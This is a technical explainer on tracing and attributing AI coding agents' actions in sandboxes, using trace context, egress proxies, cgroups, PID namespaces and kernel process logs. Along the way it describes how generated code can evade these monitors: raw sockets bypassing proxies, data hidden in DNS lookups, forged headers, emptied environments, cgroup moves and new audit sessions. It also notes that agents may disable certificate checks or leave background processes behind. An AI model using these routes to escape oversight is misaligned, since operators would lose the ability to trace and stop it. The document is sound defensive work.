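A generated script is at greater risk of losing spans because it may finish before the first batch is due. Its spans are then sent only by code that runs at exit, which Python can skip. *Spans aren't exported when using multiprocessing with fork method*, a bug report by alexmojaki, gives a short example using the tracing library Logfire. A parent process forks a worker, which records one log entry and exits. The entry appears on the console but never reaches Logfire's web interface. It does arrive if the worker explicitly sends its data before exiting, or if Python starts the worker with the "spawn" method, which launches a fresh interpreter.

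This happened because forked workers skipped the functions that a program registers to run at exit. A report on the Python bug tracker reproduces the problem with a simple cleanup function and no tracing. The Python 3.13 source code contains a fix, but alexmojaki did not see it working, so the version number alone is not enough to tell whether the problem is fixed.

Forking also disrupts tracing, because the child gets a copy of the parent's memory but not its background threads, including the one that sends spans. OpenTelemetry's *Working With Fork Process Models* warns that the child can inherit a lock that the parent was holding and wait for it forever. OpenTelemetry prefers setting up tracing after the fork. A start-up hook runs before the fork, but it can use `os.register_at_fork` to set up tracing again in each child.

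According to Python's *multiprocessing* documentation, fork has not been the default way to start workers on any platform since version 3.14. The new default on Linux, "forkserver", still creates workers by forking a helper process, so this precaution is still needed after upgrading Python.

None of this helps if the harness forcibly kills a command that has run too long. An operator can configure the library to send each span as soon as it ends, which slows the script but means fewer spans are lost. Any span still open when the process is killed is still lost.

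### Testing whether children inherit the context

An operator can check most of this in an hour, using the same sandbox image and settings as in production.

1. Relaunch the harness after any change. Anthropic's *Environment variables* says that Claude Code reads its OpenTelemetry settings only at start-up.
2. Ask the agent to run `printenv TRACEPARENT` in two separate tool calls under one prompt. The trace IDs should match and the parent span IDs should differ. If the span IDs are the same, the harness is reusing an old value.
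3. Look up both span IDs in the collector. Each should belong to the span that wraps the corresponding command.
4. Run `printenv TRACEPARENT` from a Python script that a shell script starts. Then run `env -i /usr/bin/printenv TRACEPARENT`, which clears the environment and should print nothing.
5. Send a request from an uninstrumented-looking script, one with no tracing code of its own, to a test server that logs headers. Check both the header and the span in the collector.
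6. Repeat the request from a new virtual environment, after `uv sync`, and with each HTTP client the agent commonly uses.
7. Run a script that exits immediately, one that forks a worker and one that the harness kills. Count how many of the expected spans arrive.
8. Stop the collector and run a command. Find out whether anyone would notice the missing data.

### How many of the 20 effects this recovers

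Setting `TRACEPARENT` alone recovers none of the 20 effects in the worked example, because neither `collect.py` nor anything it starts reads the variable or records a span.

Suppose instead that the sandbox's Python has a hook that reads the variable, records a short span for each process and instruments the HTTP library the scripts use. If the workers and the polling script each start in a new Python interpreter that inherits the environment, and all their spans reach the collector, the operator can trace 17 effects to the tool call. The table also shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

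| Conditions | Workers (4) | Web requests (12) | Polling script (1) | Cron job (1) | Virtual machines (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `TRACEPARENT` only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hook, with every assumption met | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Hook, but no support for the HTTP library | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hook, but workers are forked and exit without sending spans | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

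The cron job starts without `TRACEPARENT`, so the hook can only create a root span for it. If the sandbox serves a single session, the operator could store the session ID in a file there and have the hook add it to every span. That would link the job to the session, but not to the tool call that scheduled it.

The two virtual machines remain unattributed even if the hook records the requests that launched them, because an HTTP span doesn't normally include the ID of the machine the provider created. An investigator could still use the time and provider's address in those spans to search the audit log.

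The 17 also depend on `collect.py` passing its environment on to its workers. If it started them with `env={}`, a single argument in Python, they could still do their job, but their spans and those of their 12 requests would no longer be traceable to the tool call.

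## Labelling outgoing requests at a proxy

An egress proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's outgoing network traffic has to pass through it. The proxy can add trace context to a request after it has left the generated code, so the code doesn't have to read a variable, load a library or keep its environment. Even if `collect.py` starts its workers with `env={}`, a proxy can label their requests. This requires the operator to control the sandbox's network and decrypt its traffic.

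### How a proxy adds the label

Requests must reach the proxy before it can label them. Many programs read a proxy's address from variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but nothing forces them to use it. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw's account of the system at the AI company V7, shows that a few lines of Python can open a network socket and send a request that bypasses the proxy. A Docker network with no outside route blocks that request but still answers DNS lookups, which turn hostnames into addresses. A script can hide data in the names it looks up. V7 therefore gives each run its own virtual network, with a firewall that allows traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The firewall also blocks DNS lookups, and the proxy looks up hostnames itself.

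*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks coding agents' actions, applies a similar rule to system calls. A program may connect only to its own machine or to the proxy. According to Tuttle (2026) in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the hosting company Vercel instead redirects traffic on the host machine. Programs then need no proxy setting, and code inside the sandbox cannot turn the redirection off.

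The proxy next identifies the sandbox by something the code cannot choose, such as the virtual network on which the connection arrived. It cannot rely on a header in which a script names its own session, because the script could name a different one. Sandboxes on one machine may also be able to reach each other's proxies. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, connects Linux sandboxes to their proxies through socket files that other sandboxes can see, so each connection has to present a random token that belongs to one sandbox. The proxy also needs a table that matches sandboxes to sessions, which the harness updates whenever a session takes or gives up a sandbox.

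HTTPS encrypts the headers, so the proxy has to decrypt a request to label it. A client normally accepts a website's certificate only if it comes from a certificate authority (CA) that the client trusts, so the operator creates a private CA and adds it to the sandbox's trusted list. When a script connects to a website, the proxy reads the hostname from the Server Name Indication (SNI), an unencrypted field at the start of the connection, and issues its own certificate for that name. It can then decrypt the request and open a second encrypted connection to the real site. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a system in which every sandbox has its own temporary CA, and the private key stays outside the sandbox.

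Before adding anything, the proxy deletes any session header that the script set. A `traceparent` header may already be correct, because a script with a start-up hook can send one that points to its own span. The proxy can keep the header if its trace ID belongs to a trace that the harness opened for this session, and replace it otherwise. The harness has to send the proxy its trace IDs for this check, and in Claude Code they change with every prompt. A script could still name the wrong span within a valid trace, so a header that passes the check is better evidence of which session the request came from than of which tool call made it.

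The proxy then opens a span. Its parent is the span in the header the proxy kept or, if there isn't one, the tool call's span. If the proxy can't determine that either, the operator needs a span for the whole session to serve as the parent. The proxy writes its own span ID into the outgoing `traceparent`, adds the session header, logs the request and forwards it. Logging should come first because a crash between the two steps then leaves a log entry for a request that was never sent, which does less harm than an unlogged request.

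An operator who has to convince an outsider that the log is genuine needs more than a text file. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that the agent sandboxes it surveyed decide what an agent may reach but, as shipped, leave no record of those decisions that a third party can verify, while its own design signs each decision.

### One request before and after

Suppose one of the workers asks a traced service inside the user's company for a price. It sends this request:

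```
GET /prices?item=4471 HTTP/1.1
Host: prices.corp.example
User-Agent: python-requests/2.32.5
Accept: application/json
```

The proxy forwards this one:

```
GET /prices?item=4471 HTTP/1.1
Host: prices.corp.example
User-Agent: python-requests/2.32.5
Accept: application/json
traceparent: 00-5f0c6e2b9d4147a8b3e1c07a92d4f618-3c9a71e05bd2468f-01
x-agent-session: s-7f3a
```

It also writes a log entry:

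```
time=10:00:03.218 sandbox=sbx-41 session=s-7f3a
method=GET host=prices.corp.example path=/prices
received_traceparent=none span=3c9a71e05bd2468f
```

The company's service now records its span as a child of the proxy's span, `3c9a71e05bd2468f`, instead of as a root span. The field `received_traceparent` preserves what the script sent, which an investigator needs in order to tell a missing header from a forged one. The operator chooses the name `x-agent-session`.

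Internal services like this one benefit most from the label, but a sandbox proxy may block requests to them. V7's proxy rejects private addresses so that generated code cannot use it to attack internal systems. An operator with a similar rule has to make an exception for each traced service.

### Four existing designs

Most of these proxies were built to hide credentials. The operator keeps an API key outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds it to requests for the right website. Labelling requests with a session is an added use of the same proxy. LangSmith is LangChain's platform for building and monitoring agents. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) mentions network logs and added metadata only as possible extensions. V7 also built its proxy mainly for security, and simedw lists tracing among the operational benefits that followed. Vercel's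 *Sandbox firewall* names logging as a purpose, but only for requests that the operator forwards to a separate proxy.

| Design | How it identifies the sandbox | Where a session label can go | HTTPS requests it decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith auth proxy | From the sandbox's own configuration; callbacks also receive its identity | A header rule or a callback's reply | Those to hosts that match a rule or callback |
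| Cloudflare outbound Workers | By a container ID from the platform | The code that handles each request | All by default in its Sandbox product; none by default in its Containers product |
| Vercel firewall | From the sandbox's own policy; forwarded requests also carry a signed ID | A header rule or the operator's own proxy | Those to domains with a header, forwarding or response rule |
| V7 proxy | By a separate network and a signed token for each run | A Python add-on to the open-source proxy mitmproxy | All, which is mitmproxy's default |

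LangSmith's rules match requests by host, path or header. A rule could add a fixed session ID to every request for a listed host. For values that change, LangChain offers callbacks. The proxy sends the sandbox's identity to a web address the operator runs and receives headers to add. It caches each reply for a time the operator sets. Caching is fine for a session header, but a cached `traceparent` would give many requests the same parent ID. The proxy also skips the callback if a header rule already matches the request, so a rule that adds a GitHub token must also add the session label.

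Requests to AWS need different treatment, because each carries a signature calculated from the request and a secret key. LangSmith puts placeholder keys in the sandbox, and the AWS tools sign requests with them. The proxy then replaces each signature with one made from real credentials, which it holds outside the sandbox.

This would change the audit trail in the worked example. `collect.py` signs its launch requests with the build account's key, but the proxy replaces any existing signature. AWS would therefore record the credential the operator configured for the sandbox, or refuse the launches if that credential lacks permission. If many sandboxes share one credential, the AWS log won't show which one made a request, which is a reason to issue a separate credential for each session. LangSmith's AWS rules do not accept extra headers, so they cannot also add a session label.

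Cloudflare's outbound Workers are small JavaScript programs that handle each request. The platform passes the container ID to the program, so the sandboxed code has no say in it. A labelling handler could be this short:

```js
MySandbox.outbound = async (request, env, ctx) => {
  const session = await env.SESSIONS.get(ctx.containerId);
  const labelled = new Request(request);
  labelled.headers.set("x-agent-session", session);
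  labelled.headers.set("traceparent", await startSpan(session, request));
  return fetch(labelled);
};
```

`SESSIONS` is the operator's table of which session holds which container, and `startSpan` stands for code that records a span and returns the header. In this version, `set` overwrites any `traceparent` that the script supplied, even a correct one. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, a handler for a specific host takes precedence over the general one, so each host-specific handler needs the labelling lines too.

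Vercel's header rules contain fixed values, which suit a session ID. Vercel notes that an injected header overwrites one with the same name from the sandbox, which removes forgeries. But a fixed `traceparent` would stay the same until someone changed the policy. To put a new `traceparent` on every request, the operator can have Vercel forward requests to the operator's own proxy, along with a signed token containing the sandbox's ID. A rule can be limited to certain paths or methods, but requests outside those limits go straight to the website without a label.

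V7 puts its token in the proxy's address, `http://x:<token>@proxy:8080`. Programs that use the address send the token with each plain HTTP request and at the start of each HTTPS tunnel. The token identifies the customer and the run's permissions. Generated code can read it, so V7 makes it short-lived.

Some header rules cover too few domains to label an agent's requests to any supplier it finds. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* allows at most ten exact domains per sandbox, which is enough to add credentials for a few known services.

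### Adding context from the host kernel

OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI) adds trace context without a proxy. It observes requests from outside the application using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs in the kernel. According to OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI*, it can write `traceparent` into outgoing HTTP requests whatever language the program uses. The feature is off until an operator sets `OTEL_EBPF_BPF_CONTEXT_PROPAGATION=all`. OpenTelemetry (2026) made a stable 1.0 release the project's main goal for the year, and OBI's setup examples now use version 1.0.0.

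With HTTPS, OBI edits network packets after the program has encrypted its request, so it cannot insert a header. It attaches the context to the TCP/IP packet instead, where only another OBI installation will read it. An egress proxy that decrypts requests sends new packets of its own, so the context would be lost there. For programs written in Go, however, OBI can write the header into memory before encryption. This requires extensive privileges, and kernel lockdown mode, which Secure Boot usually turns on, blocks it.

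OBI also has trouble finding the right parent for an agent's requests. It looks for the incoming request a program is handling and treats it as the parent of the outgoing one. `collect.py` started from a shell command and isn't handling any request, so OBI would give its requests new trace IDs with no link to the tool call. OBI can relate some child processes to the original request, so a link might be possible if a small server in the sandbox received each command over HTTP and ran it as a child process. But OpenTelemetry's *Trace context association in OBI* warns that OBI can still lose track of background jobs and delayed tasks, such as the polling script.

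OBI keeps any `traceparent` that the program has added, even a forged one. If the sandbox is a virtual machine with its own kernel, OBI on the host cannot observe the processes inside it. For agent sandboxes, OBI is most useful for unencrypted requests between an operator's own services. A decrypting proxy covers far more of the requests that generated code sends.

### Which tool call sent the request

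The proxy can identify the sandbox from the connection's network, but several tool calls may be running in that sandbox at once. Suppose the third tool call runs `collect.py` from 10:00:00 to 10:00:04, and the fourth installs a package from 10:00:02 to 10:00:09. A request that leaves at 10:00:03 could have come from either call.

The harness can give each command its own token in the proxy's address, extending V7's design from runs to tool calls. Background processes keep the token they started with, so a request from the polling script at 10:05 can still be traced to the third call. But the token is in the environment, so it has some of the weaknesses of `TRACEPARENT`. A script can discard it or copy another command's token. A program that ignores proxy settings never sends it, and neither does one whose traffic the host redirects, because the program doesn't know there is a proxy. The proxy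 should therefore still identify the sandbox independently and use the token only to narrow a request down to a command.

OpenAI tried something similar in Codex. *feat(network-proxy): structured policy signaling and attempt correlation to core* had the proxy read an attempt ID from each request, so that Codex could match a blocked request to the command that sent it. A later change, *Refactor network approvals to host/protocol/port scope*, stopped putting these IDs in proxy addresses. Codex now asks for approval by destination, and if two commands contact the same website at the same time, they share a prompt. The user gets fewer prompts, but the approval no longer shows which command sent the request.

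Source-port lookup works without the program's help. Every TCP connection has a port number at the sender's end, and the kernel can map it to the process that owns it. An earlier version of NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, used the process ID to find the executable behind each connection and then traced that process's parents, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*. To link the process to a tool call, the operator also needs a record of which processes each call started.

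The lookup has to happen while the connection is open, because a short-lived process may exit and another may reuse the port. Address translation between the sandbox and the proxy can change the port number. A process can also send data over a connection that its parent opened, so the lookup may find the wrong process. Knowing only the executable isn't enough, since two tool calls may both be running `python3`.

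The simplest option is to compare the request's time with the start and end of each tool call. In the example, the request at 10:00:03 matches two calls, so the ambiguity is at least obvious. The comparison is more misleading for the polling script. If the script's 10:05 request goes out while only the ninth call is running, the request is matched to that call, even though the two are unrelated.

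An operator can combine these methods by using the command's token where there is one, checking it against the source port, and falling back to the session when neither identifies the command. A time window should never determine a span's parent. If the timing narrows the source to a few calls, the proxy can add a span link to each and mark the links as candidates.

### How labelling fails

**Certificates.** Some programs accept only particular certificates for a website (pinning), so they reject the proxy's. The proxy's log then shows a failed TLS handshake with no request after it. The log looks much the same when a program doesn't have the proxy's certificate authority (CA) in its trusted list, but that is easier to fix. Programs look for trusted CAs in different places, so V7 sets five environment variables to cover them. Java often needs a separate import. simedw warns that if one tool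 still fails, an agent may "fix" the error by turning off certificate checks in its code.

**Undecrypted traffic.** LangSmith passes HTTPS through unchanged if the host is allowed but matches no rule or callback. Vercel does the same for allowed domains with no rule that requires decryption. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a setting, `tls: skip`, that does this for a chosen destination. The operator may still have a record of the connection, which is enough to trace it to a session, but has no record of the individual requests inside it. A connection with a large amount of data and no logged requests is the usual sign of undecrypted traffic.

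The SNI in such a record can also show the wrong destination. Vercel warns that a client can put an allowed hostname in the SNI and a different one in the encrypted `Host` header, and that some shared servers will use the one in the header. A proxy that decrypts the request can log both names and flag a mismatch.

**Raw TCP.** Database and SSH connections have no HTTP headers to label. LangSmith lets them through unchanged for organisations with unrestricted network access. By default, customers without an Enterprise plan can reach only a managed list of hosts and ports, mostly for HTTPS, and must request access to a database outside that list. Cloudflare's handlers receive only traffic on ports 80 and 443. Vercel ignores header rules on Postgres connections, and traffic it allows by address range skips header injection. Docker (*Network policies*) blocks raw TCP and UDP from its sandboxes,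 as V7 does. An operator who needs a database connection can at least log its destination, start time and size.

HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, which uses UDP and so bypasses a proxy that handles only TCP. E2B's *internet access* says its domain rules do not support QUIC. The usual remedy is to block QUIC. The setup in Freestyle's *inspect sandbox traffic with mitmproxy* rejects UDP on port 443 so that clients fall back to HTTPS over TCP, which the proxy can decrypt. If the firewall allows UDP on that port, some requests are probably going unlabelled.

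Operators use bypass lists, often set through the `NO_PROXY` variable, to exempt hosts from a proxy when it causes problems with pinned certificates or slows traffic. These exemptions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. A host that appears in the firewall's records but never in the proxy's is probably on a bypass list, unless the traffic went around the proxy some other way.

**Signed requests.** A request's signature may cover some of its headers. Adding `traceparent` normally causes no trouble if the signature doesn't cover it, but changing or deleting a signed header invalidates the signature. When this happens, a run of authentication errors starts when labelling does. The proxy then has to re-sign the request, as LangSmith's does for AWS, or leave the headers alone and rely on its log.

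A supplier's website may ignore `traceparent`, and the operator cannot tell from outside whether it does. The proxy still records its own span and log entry, so the request can be attributed either way. If the website ignores the header, only the part of the trace beyond the proxy is missing.

A constant session ID or shared trace ID lets an outside supplier recognise which requests belong together, even if they come from different addresses. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to check that a target doesn't log or echo injected credentials, and the same caution applies to session IDs. If the target echoes an ID, the generated code receives it too. The safest arrangement is to log every request but add the headers only to requests for an approved list of the operator's own services.

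**Failing open or closed.** If the proxy stops working, the sandbox can either connect directly or lose its connection. LangSmith rejects a request with error 502 when a callback fails. E2B lets operators supply their own proxy and cuts off outgoing connections if that proxy is unreachable. These failures interrupt the agent's work, so somebody notices them.

Direct connections are harder to notice. According to Anthropic's *network proxy*, the sandboxed shell of Claude Cowork on Linux receives no proxy settings, and its commands connect directly. An operator can test for this by stopping the proxy and running `curl` in the sandbox. If the request succeeds, some of the sandbox's traffic can bypass the proxy.

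### What happens to the 12 requests

The result depends on which traffic the proxy decrypts and whether the workers can avoid it.

| Setup | What the operator's records contain | Requests traced to the session | Requests traced to the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts it | 12 requests, with host and path | 12 | 0 |
| The same, with a token for each command | 12 requests, with host and path | 12 | 12, if the workers send the token |
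| Supplier websites pass through undecrypted | Connections only | 0 | 0 |
| The workers ignore the proxy, and nothing forces them to use it | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the first setup, a time window would give the right answer if no other tool call was running. When the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic to a website, the operator can trace the connections to the session but cannot count the requests. For example, if four workers each used one connection to send three requests to the same website, the record would show four connections but not the twelve requests.

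The effect of starting a worker with an empty environment (`env={}`) depends on the proxy design. Under V7's design, the worker loses the proxy's address and tries to look up the website's hostname itself. The sandbox has no DNS, so the lookup fails before the worker opens any connection that the firewall could log. When the host redirects traffic, as in Vercel's design, all 12 requests succeed and the proxy can label them, but the worker loses any per-command token.

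A proxy that decrypts calls to AWS would also log the two launch requests. AWS returns the new machines' IDs in its replies, so a proxy that records those IDs can link both machines to the session. The proxy would then cover 14 of the 20 effects, compared with 17 for the start-up hook at its best. However, the hook's figure depends on how every script behaves, while the proxy's depends mostly on settings the operator controls. The remaining six effects are the four workers, the polling script and the cron job. The proxy can log requests from all of them but doesn't record the processes themselves.

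### Cutting egress to stop a session

An operator can stop a session's network activity by blocking everything at the proxy. In Vercel, the command is `sandbox.update({ networkPolicy: 'deny-all' })`, which also blocks DNS and needs no restart. Cloudflare's example is a handler called `noHttp` that answers every request with error 403. Blocking at the proxy is quicker than finding each process, and it also cuts off processes that nobody has found yet.

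Connections that are already open may survive an attempt to cut off a run's access. V7's firewall accepts packets on established connections before it checks their destination. Removing the proxy from the list of allowed destinations would therefore block new connections but not an upload in progress, unless the operator also closes connections at the proxy. Revoking the run's token would not stop an open HTTPS tunnel either, because V7 checks the token only when the tunnel starts. In Cloudflare's design, an open HTTP connection switches to the new handler at its next request. But `noHttp` doesn't affect other ports, so a database connection continues unless the operator has also disabled general internet access.

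The operator needs to confirm that the block is working. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, describes a proxy whose policy-change call returns only once the new policy is in force. Vercel applies a new policy to the running sandbox and then saves the policy, and either step can fail. If Vercel's cached status wrongly lists a sandbox as stopped, the update saves the policy for later without applying it to the running sandbox. NVIDIA's rules for individual HTTP requests start in audit mode, which logs violations but lets the requests through. The operator could find most of these problems by sending a test request from inside the sandbox and then checking for open connections.

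Processes keep running after the network is blocked. The polling script can still change files in the sandbox, so the operator has to stop the processes as well. Cutting egress first helps because a script then can't rent another machine while the operator is looking for the script. The block doesn't affect the two virtual machines that `collect.py` already launched, since their traffic doesn't go through the sandbox's proxy.

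## Accounting for every process in the sandbox

A process that never uses the network leaves nothing in a proxy's log. The kernel creates every process, so its records don't depend on what generated code does. To use the kernel's records, an operator needs a label that each new process inherits and that generated code cannot remove, as well as a log entry made when each process starts.

### Why parent process IDs are not enough

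Suppose the third tool call in a session starts a shell with process ID 4200, which runs `collect.py` as process 4201. The four workers are processes 4202 to 4205, and the polling script is 4206.

| Time | Event | Parent ID of the polling script |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:03 | `collect.py` (4201) starts the polling script (4206) | 4201 |
| 10:00:04 | `collect.py` exits, and the tool call returns | 1 |
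| 10:25:00 | Another session starts a `git` command, which receives the free ID 4201 | 1 |

Once `collect.py` has exited, the parent ID no longer distinguishes the polling script from other orphans on the machine.

A saved list of processes helps only if it includes start times, because Linux reuses process IDs. It assigns them in rising order and returns to low numbers after reaching a limit, so a busy machine with a low limit can reuse an ID within minutes. If a list saved at 10:00:03 shows process 4201 without a start time, and Linux later gives that ID to `git`, an investigator who looks it up at 10:25 finds `git` and blames the wrong session.

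Lists also miss short-lived processes. *Process execution*, part of the documentation for Tetragon, an open-source tool that records kernel events, has an example in which the command `whoami` starts and exits within about a millisecond.

The harness can become the parent of its orphaned descendants by taking the subreaper role. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, an orphan goes to its nearest living ancestor with that role, so the polling script would become a child of the harness. If each session has its own harness process, the script's parent ID then identifies the session until the harness exits, but it doesn't identify the tool call. *Agent-Warden* also warns that the summary its monitor writes when a process exits may name a subreaper, such as the service manager systemd, instead of the program that started the process.

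Leftover processes are common enough to plan for. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, reports that the Claude and Gemini command-line agents leave background processes behind.

### Cgroups

According to the kernel's reference document, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), every process belongs to exactly one cgroup, and a new process starts in the cgroup of the process that forked it. Neither the parent's exit nor an empty environment changes the new process's cgroup.

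Cgroups appear as directories. A launcher outside the sandbox can create one for the session and another inside it for each tool call:

```
S=/sys/fs/cgroup/agents/s-7f3a
mkdir -p $S/call-03
sh -c "echo \$\$ > $S/call-03/cgroup.procs; exec python3 collect.py"
```

The inner shell moves itself into the group by writing its process ID to `cgroup.procs`, then uses exec to become `collect.py`. The move must come first because moving a process does not move its existing children. If the launcher started `collect.py` before moving it, any worker already running would stay outside the group. A real launcher would also enter the sandbox and drop its privileges before running the script.

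When the tool call returns, `call-03/cgroup.procs` contains one line, the ID of the polling script. The file `cgroup.events` shows `populated 1`, which means a process in the group is still alive. The kernel sends a notification when this value changes, so an operator doesn't have to check repeatedly to learn that a session has really ended.

Some harnesses keep one shell open for several tool calls, so the launcher has to move that shell to a new group before each call. Background jobs from earlier calls stay in their old groups, so they can still be attributed to the calls that started them. But Heo discourages frequent moves because they have relatively high overhead and because memory the process already uses still counts toward the old group.

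Each cgroup also has resource counters. The CPU time in `cpu.stat` includes processes that have already exited, so it is a useful check on other records. If `cpu.stat` for `call-03` shows 40 seconds of CPU time and the process log accounts for only two, the log is probably incomplete.

The label is reliable only if generated code cannot change it. An unprivileged process can move another process only if it can write to `cgroup.procs` in both the destination group and the nearest group that contains both source and destination. Code that controls the session's directory can therefore move processes within it but not out of it. A script could still move itself from `call-03` to `call-04`, so the session label is stronger evidence than the tool call label. For containers, the kernel can enforce a similar boundary with the `nsdelegate` mount option. Datadog's `cgroup_write` event records one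 process moving another to a cgroup.

To stop everything in the session, an operator writes to one file:

```
echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/agents/s-7f3a/cgroup.kill
```

The kernel then kills every process in the group and in the groups below it, including any that are forking at that moment. A script that reads `cgroup.procs` and kills the IDs one by one could miss a new child, or kill an unrelated process that has reused an ID. The harness should be in a separate group, because killing it would destroy any trace data it hadn't sent.

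An operator who wants to examine the processes first can pause them by writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze`. Freezing can take time, so the operator should wait until `cgroup.events` shows `frozen 1`.

### PID namespaces and audit sessions

A PID namespace is a group of processes with its own set of process IDs, and it is harder to leave than a cgroup. The kernel sets a process's namespace at creation and never changes it, according to the Linux manual page *pid_namespaces(7)*. A process can start children in a namespace nested inside its own but cannot enter an outer one. If the first process in a namespace exits, the kernel kills all the others, so an operator can stop a container by killing that process from the host.

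Giving each tool call its own namespace would identify the call, but it would kill the call's background jobs as soon as the namespace's first process exited. An agent that starts a development server in one call and tests it in the next would find the server gone, so namespaces are better suited to whole sessions.

They also complicate the record, because a process has a different ID at each level of nesting. The polling script might be process 4206 on the host and process 57 in its container. In Tetragon's example, the record for `whoami` includes both IDs, 51583 on the host and 50 in the container, so an investigator can match it with logs from either.

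The Linux audit system, which records security events, has its own session number, designed after a Red Hat customer asked for a way to distinguish two logins by the same user. In the design from Red Hat Bugzilla's *audit functionality to trace session-level user activity* (2007), every process inherits the number at fork. The kernel assigns a new number whenever a program sets the process's login user ID. An investigator can read a live process's number from `/proc/PID/sessionid`.

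This works well for an agent that has its own login on a shared machine, but less well in containers, which a background service usually starts without a login. Their processes then share the placeholder value 4294967295, which appears as the login user ID in Tetragon's example. According to Linux kernel documentation, setting this ID requires no permission while it is unset, so generated code may be able to give itself a new audit session. A launcher can prevent this by setting the ID itself and turning on the kernel feature that makes the ID immutable.

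Cron changes the audit session even on a correctly configured system. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)* (2023) lists `crond` among the programs that should set the login user ID, so the job in the worked example would get a new session number when it runs.

| What happens | Parent ID | Cgroup | PID namespace | Audit session ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent exits | Changes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
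| Privileged code moves a process to another cgroup | Stays | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| Cron inside the sandbox starts a job | Leads to cron | Cron's group, within the session | The sandbox's | New number |
| A service outside the sandbox does the work | Leads to the service | The service's | The service's | The service's, or a new number |

### One container or virtual machine per session

Standard container software gives each container its own cgroup and normally its own PID namespace. Running one container per session therefore provides both labels without a special launcher, as long as the operator records which session used each container and when.

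*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested this arrangement by running 30 sessions of Claude's command-line agent, three at a time, each in a new Docker container with its own recorder. None of the 8,240 events in the sessions' logs carried the marker of another session running at the same time. The test counted wrongly attributed events but not missing ones, so a recorder that lost half its data could have had the same result. The paper excludes agents that run directly on a shared host without a wrapper, long-running agents that start before the recorder, and agents built into code editors.

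A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. If it serves only one session, every process inside belongs to that session, and shutting down the microVM stops them all. But the recorder has to run inside the microVM, where generated code with root access could turn it off, so it should send each event out immediately.

### Recording each process

Labels on live processes are no help once a process has exited, so the operator also needs a log of process events. A fork event records the parent before it can change, and an exec event adds the program and its arguments. An exit event shows when the process ended and usually whether it succeeded. For the polling script, the log might begin like this:

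```
10:00:03.118 fork pid=4206 parent=4201 cgroup=/agents/s-7f3a/call-03
10:00:03.121 exec pid=4206 args="python3 poll.py"
10:00:04.002 exit pid=4201 code=0
```

The link to `collect.py` is now permanent. Process 4206 has no exit event, so the script is still running unless the recorder lost the event.

Many tools log exec but not fork. Datadog, for example, notes that its exec event does not trigger on a fork. Python can create workers by forking without calling exec, so a log of exec events could show `collect.py` and the polling script but none of the four workers.

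An operator can collect these events with Linux audit rules that log chosen system calls, or with eBPF programs. Tetragon and AgentSight both use eBPF. Zheng and colleagues describe how AgentSight follows fork and exec inside the kernel so that it can discard events from unrelated processes.

Tetragon gives each process an `exec_id` and stores its parent's ID beside it. The ID in Tetragon's example is base64-encoded text that decodes to `kind-control-plane:11428615636901:51583`, which combines the machine's name, the process's start time in nanoseconds since the machine booted, and the process ID. A later process that received the number 51583 would have a different start time and therefore a different `exec_id`. Elastic, whose software stores and searches logs, uses the field `process.entity_id` for the same purpose.

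| Field to keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| Machine name, process ID and start time | Together they identify one process even after its ID is reused |
| The same three values for the parent | They preserve the process tree after the parent exits |
| Program path, arguments and working directory | They show what ran, though arguments may include passwords |
| Cgroup path and container ID | They link the process to the session and perhaps the tool call |
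| Process ID inside the container | It matches logs written there |
| Audit session number | It helps on machines where agents have their own logins |
| Exit time and exit code | They show what is still running and what failed |

OpenTelemetry has standard names for some of these, including `process.linux.cgroup` and `process.parent_pid`. The harness should also log the process ID and start time of the shell it launches for each tool call. An investigator can then follow the fork events from any process back to that shell, even without a separate cgroup for each call.

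### The cost of recording and the events it loses

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much CPU time this kind of recording adds. The researchers ran the `echo` program 50,000 times in a row inside a Docker container on a 24-core machine and compared CPU time with and without an eBPF program that recorded each new process. The extra CPU time was between 1.04% and 1.30%, depending on the type of eBPF program.

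Those figures are for recording an operation when it starts, which doesn't show whether the kernel then allowed it. Recording the outcome as well raised the overhead to about 2% for most of the program types tested at the kernel's security checks. It stayed at 1.13% for programs that use the kernel's interface for security modules (LSM), because the kernel runs them only after the other modules have approved the operation.

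The researchers then ran the same workload in two containers and recorded only one. An LSM program attached directly to that container's cgroup added 0.45% overhead, while one that ran for both containers and checked which cgroup each process belonged to added 0.85%. Recording everything and filtering it later added 1.66%. These differences would presumably be larger on a host with many sandboxes. The tests recorded only process creation, so a full log with arguments and exit events would add more overhead.

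In the complete systems Houssel and colleagues tested, lost events were a much bigger problem than CPU time. SPADE, a research tool that reads events from the audit system, added 13.4% overhead to the process workload and lost between 91% and 99% of the events the researchers expected. eAudit, which uses eBPF and writes a plain stream of events, lost none in any workload. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the graph of connections that SPADE and similar tools build while recording, which eAudit does not build. This favours writing the raw events first and working out the process tree afterwards.

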